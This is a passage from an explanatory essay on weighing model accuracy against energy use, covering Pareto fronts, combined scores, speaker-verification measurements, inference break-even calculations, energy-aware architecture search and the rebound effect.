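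Dividing accuracy by energy gives B a score of 90, D a score of 23.5, and the useless model A a score of 1,000. The ratio mostly ranks usable models by energy, because their energy use can differ by a factor of a hundred while their accuracy rarely differs by more than a few tens of per cent. It also fully counts the accuracy that guessing would achieve.

A dominated model can even outrank one on the Pareto front. C scores 44.5, well above D. In Garrab and colleagues' results, U-Net beats EfficientNet on both accuracy and emissions, but EfficientNet also ranks above ResNet, the most accurate model.

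A less extreme score comes from *PePR* (2024), a paper on medical image analysis:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + resource use)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and resource use is rescaled so that the model that uses the most has a value of 1. The useless model now scores 0.10, B scores 0.83 and D scores 0.71. But the scores depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a sixth model that uses 400 kWh raises B to 0.90 and D to 0.93, so D overtakes B although neither has changed. The user can give accuracy more weight through an extra setting, but has to choose its value.

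In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence (2026) argue for keeping the two measures separate, because a single number can leave out useful detail. That seems right, since a combined score depends on a judgement about how much energy a point of accuracy is worth, which readers may not notice or agree with.

### Rules that state the trade-off openly

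A user who knows what the task requires can set a minimum accuracy and choose the model that reaches it with the least energy. With a minimum of 90%, that model is B, and with 93% it is D. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that must satisfy at least 90% of users.

A user with a fixed energy budget can choose the most accurate model within it. For a budget of 5 kWh, that is model D. This rule suits a laboratory with a limited allocation on a shared cluster.

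When neither limit is fixed, the useful figure is the extra energy per extra point of accuracy between neighbours on the front. Going from B to D adds 3 kWh for four points, or 0.75 kWh per point, while going from D to E adds 8 kWh for one point. This jump doesn't show up if E's total energy is divided by its accuracy, because 12 kWh over 95 points is only 0.13 kWh per point.

Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, provide figures for a real Pareto front. They trained 15 versions of ResNet to recognise whether two recordings come from the same speaker, all on V100 GPUs with the same data and for 42 epochs. They measured quality by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system is as likely to accept a stranger as to reject the right person.

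Seven of the 15 are on the front. A ResNet has four stages of repeated blocks, and two of the seven concentrate their blocks in a single stage. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Network | Training energy (kWh) | Average error | Extra kWh per point of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, quarter width | 34 | 4.58% | |
| ResNet-50, half width | 40 | 3.89% | 8 |
| ResNet-50, most blocks in stage 3 | 49 | 3.68% | 44 |
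| ResNet-50, most blocks in stage 2 | 52 | 3.65% | 91 |
| ResNet-101 | 135 | 3.54% | 760 |
| ResNet-200 | 223 | 3.44% | 870 |
| ResNet-419 | 896 | 3.35% | 7,500 |

Leguillier and colleagues recommend the standard ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 for general use, but neither is on the Pareto front. The half-width ResNet-50 dominates ResNet-34, which used 46 kWh and had an error of 3.90%. The version with most blocks in stage 3 dominates the standard ResNet-50, which used slightly more energy and had an error of 3.75%. These gaps are small, and repeated runs might reverse them. The energy figures look noisy, since the smaller ResNet-18 used 63 kWh, more than ResNet-34.

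The same experiment shows why the front should use kilowatt-hours and not emissions. Training ResNet-101 used 39% less electricity than training ResNet-200 but emitted more, 4.3 kg against 3.1 kg. The monitoring software can use live data for the French grid, so the difference is probably due to ResNet-101 training when the grid was dirtier, which has nothing to do with its architecture.

### Diminishing returns

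The steep rise in the last column of the speaker-recognition table is a common pattern. In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that a model's performance grows at best logarithmically with its size, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the size again. In one of their examples, moving from ResNet to its successor ResNeXt took almost 35% more operations per image and improved accuracy on ImageNet by 0.5 points. They described similar patterns for the amount of training data and the number of experiments, and asked researchers to publish curves of accuracy against computing budget.

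Later energy measurements also show diminishing returns in accuracy. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024) measured the energy that 1,200 trained ImageNet classifiers use per image, not the energy used to train them. The first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, the second to 87% and the third to 90%, while the last added almost nothing. Extending the paper's fitted curve to 100% accuracy gives 207 MWh per image. This illustrates how steep the curve is but is not a forecast, because there are no data near that point.

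When accuracy is already high, a small gain in percentage points can matter more than it appears to. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, just as going from 80% to 90% does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that halving the errors can matter a great deal in a task with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability and any error ruins the task, a model with 98% accuracy per step has about an even chance of completing 34 steps, while a model with 99% accuracy has about the same chance of completing 69. Real models don't fully meet these assumptions, since their accuracy can change over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

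Diminishing returns describe the cost of better results at one moment. Over time, the cost of any given result has fallen quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted

capability = k × log(training FLOPs) + b

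where k is the benefit of more compute and b captures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

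The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold reductions, but Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold reduction, for reasons Ho and colleagues could not identify. Older estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 9 months for ImageNet and every 8.4 months for language models, which is a reduction of about 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold a year, respectively.

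Small models may have gained much less from better algorithms than the 22,000-fold increase in efficiency that an earlier study estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed. They could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at that scale, even after adding estimates from other papers. Most of the larger figure seems to come from improvements whose benefits grow with compute, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to transformers.

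In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. A trial with small models would have correctly picked the transformer but badly underestimated how much energy it would save at full size.

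### When a small gain is worth its energy

The value of an extra point of accuracy depends on how serious an error is and how many decisions the model will make. Suppose a larger network takes 3,000 kWh more to train and has an error rate 0.1 percentage points lower. Over a million decisions, it avoids 1,000 errors, using 3 kWh of extra training energy for each, or about 1.3 kg of CO2 at the 2024 world average carbon intensity.

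That is little energy to spend avoiding a missed tumour, but a lot to spend avoiding a badly sorted holiday photo. Xu et al. and Garrab et al. both make an exception for uses such as medical imaging, where they accept that small improvements can justify much more computation. But high stakes alone don't justify a larger model, because the benefit also depends on how many decisions it makes. If the hospital made only 1,000 such decisions before replacing the model, the extra 3,000 kWh would avoid one error.

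The accuracy gain also has to hold on the data the model will be used on. ResNet-419 used 673 kWh more than ResNet-200 and had an average error 0.09 points lower across five test sets. On the two sets that differ most from the training data, the error fell from 10.81% to 10.37% on one and rose from 3.46% to 3.48% on the other. For recordings like those in the second set, the extra energy would not have improved accuracy.

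### Energy used after training

Training happens once per version of a model, while a popular model may run billions of times. Yang and colleagues cite figures from Meta that allocate 10% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to use. Google's figures for 2019 to 2021 attribute 40% of its machine-learning energy to training and 60% to use. These are company-wide averages from several years ago, and the split for an individual model can be very different.

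If one architecture costs more to train but less to run, the number of uses at which it becomes the better choice is

break-even uses = extra training energy ÷ energy saved per use

Suppose model B takes 4,000 kWh more to train than model A but saves 0.2 watt-hours per use. B saves back the extra 4 million watt-hours after 20 million uses. A service with a million uses a day reaches that point in 20 days. A research tool with 1,000 uses a day would need almost 55 years, so A is the better choice for it.

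The energy figures for training and use must cover the same equipment. If the training figure covered the whole facility but the use figure covered only the GPUs, the break-even point would look about twice as distant as it is. The calculation also starts again whenever the developer retrains the model.

The emissions calculation may need different carbon intensities for training and use. If B is trained on a grid at 0.05 kg per kWh and used on one at 0.445, its extra training emits 200 kg and each use saves 0.089 grams. The break-even point then falls from 20 million uses to about 2.2 million.

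Leguillier and colleagues measured the energy used in both training and running the networks. After training, they ran the six networks that differ only in depth through CommonBench, a collection of recordings with more than 9.7 million pairs to compare. At full 32-bit precision, ResNet-50 used 3.11 kWh per pass and ResNet-200 used 8.51 kWh. At these rates, running the network would use more energy than training it after about 17 passes for ResNet-50 and 26 for ResNet-200.

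In their results, ResNet-18 took 16.9 kWh more to train than ResNet-34 but used 0.73 kWh less per pass, so it would use less energy overall after 23 passes. However, ResNet-18 is less accurate, and its surprisingly high training figure may not be repeatable.

Changing the precision saved energy more reliably than changing the network. Mixed precision, which uses both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, cut the energy per pass by 21% to 38% and left the error rates almost unchanged. ResNet-50 at mixed precision used less energy than ResNet-34 at full precision and was more accurate. Such savings are worth trying on every candidate before comparing architectures, because they can change the ranking.

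A language model's energy per use also depends on the length of its answers. Reasoning models take more energy to post-train, and they also write far more text per question, so they can use much more energy per question than non-reasoning models with the same architecture.

### Letting a program search for the architecture

Neural architecture search automatically tries many designs, traditionally with accuracy as the only goal. An energy-aware search adds energy as a second objective and produces a Pareto front instead of a single best design.

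ECOpt, which Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues built, starts by training and measuring a few designs spread across the available options. It fits two statistical models to the results, one to predict the accuracy of untried designs and one to predict their energy use, each with an estimate of uncertainty. It then trains the design with the largest expected improvement to the Pareto front, adds the result to its data and repeats.

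To compare possible improvements, ECOpt calculates the area that the front dominates, measured from a deliberately poor reference point. For example, if the reference point is 80% accuracy and 10 kWh, and the front consists of the invented models B (90%, 1 kWh) and D (94%, 4 kWh), B covers an area of 10 points × 9 kWh = 90 and D adds 4 × 6 = 24, for a total of 114. A new design with 92% accuracy at 2 kWh would raise the total to 118. A design with 89% accuracy at 2 kWh would add nothing, because B is more accurate and uses less energy.

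By default, "energy" here means the energy the trained model uses, measured with CodeCarbon. The experiments kept settings such as the number of epochs fixed. Someone who wants to reduce training energy has to make it an objective instead.

Measuring every candidate is slow, so other searches predict the energy. One approach adds up predictions for the individual layers, but Getzner and colleagues found that these totals predicted the energy of real image classifiers poorly. Another approach uses a benchmark. A research team trains a large sample of designs once, records their accuracy and energy, and fits a predictor to the results. Other researchers can then test their search methods on the predictor without training any designs.

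Such a benchmark is only as good as its measurements. Kocher and colleagues proposed guidelines in 2025 after repeating the data collection for one of them, EA-HAS-Bench, on a server with H100 GPUs. The guidelines set three requirements:

- Energy readings must be reliable even for short runs, because many search methods discard designs after a few epochs. The per-epoch readings from nvidia-smi failed this test.
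- The designs should range from light to heavy GPU use. The ones Kocher and colleagues sampled drew between 146 and 305 watts and never used more than about 40% of the GPU. A ranking from that range may not hold for networks that fill the chip, or for a small battery-powered device.
- The reported cost should cover the whole machine, in both training and use. On their server, the GPUs accounted for less than half of the energy even when all four were training.

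The tests ran on only one server and one type of GPU, so the figures may differ on other hardware, but the requirements apply to any benchmark of this kind.

The break-even calculation should include the energy used by the search. If a search trains 50 candidates at 100 kWh each, it uses 5,000 kWh. A design that saves 0.2 watt-hours per use would need 25 million uses to save that much. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found that ECOpt can save more energy than it uses, which is plausible for a heavily used model. A search for a model that few people will run probably wastes energy, unless later models reuse the design, as Google's chatbot Meena did with the Evolved Transformer. Stopping poor candidates early, as Schwartz and colleagues recommend, reduces the search's energy use in either case.

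### The rebound objection

Choosing efficient architectures may not reduce total energy use, because developers may train more or larger models if training becomes cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect. The classic case is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this argument to AI. It gives two conditions for a direct rebound, improved efficiency and demand that rises when costs fall. It predicts that even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into longer reasoning and wider use.

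The size of a rebound is

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a company trains 100 models a year at 10 MWh each, and a new architecture halves the energy per model. The expected saving is 500 MWh a year. If the company responds by training 150 models, it saves only 250 MWh, a rebound of 50%. If it responds by training 250, its total energy use rises from 1,000 to 1,250 MWh.

The overall trend is consistent with the objection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. Developers have mostly used those gains to build more capable models. Efficiency gains in running trained models may be following a similar pattern. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google's claim that the energy for a typical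 Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and notes that the company still expects rising energy demand from AI to make its emissions harder to cut.

Efficiency and training compute have risen together, but this does not prove that efficiency caused the growth in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the same period. It seems unlikely that such a small gain caused such a large increase. Competition and investment would probably have led to much larger runs anyway, and without the efficiency gains those runs would have produced weaker models but might not have used less electricity.

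Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence for the rebound effect is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls it one of the best-supported ways AI harms the environment. But a review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), found that research on such system-wide effects is limited and mostly conceptual. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the rebound effect to automated evaluation, warns against treating it as a law, because a rebound depends on how demand responds and what other costs remain, and may be only partial.

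The likely rebound therefore depends on who is choosing the architecture. A hospital that needs one image classifier will not train ten just because each takes less energy, so it keeps nearly the whole saving. A frontier laboratory that has already reserved a cluster for three months will probably fill it whatever architecture it picks. A more efficient architecture would then give it a better model for the same electricity and emissions. Lowering those emissions would take a limit on total energy or emissions, and an efficient architecture would let the laboratory meet that limit while giving up less capability.
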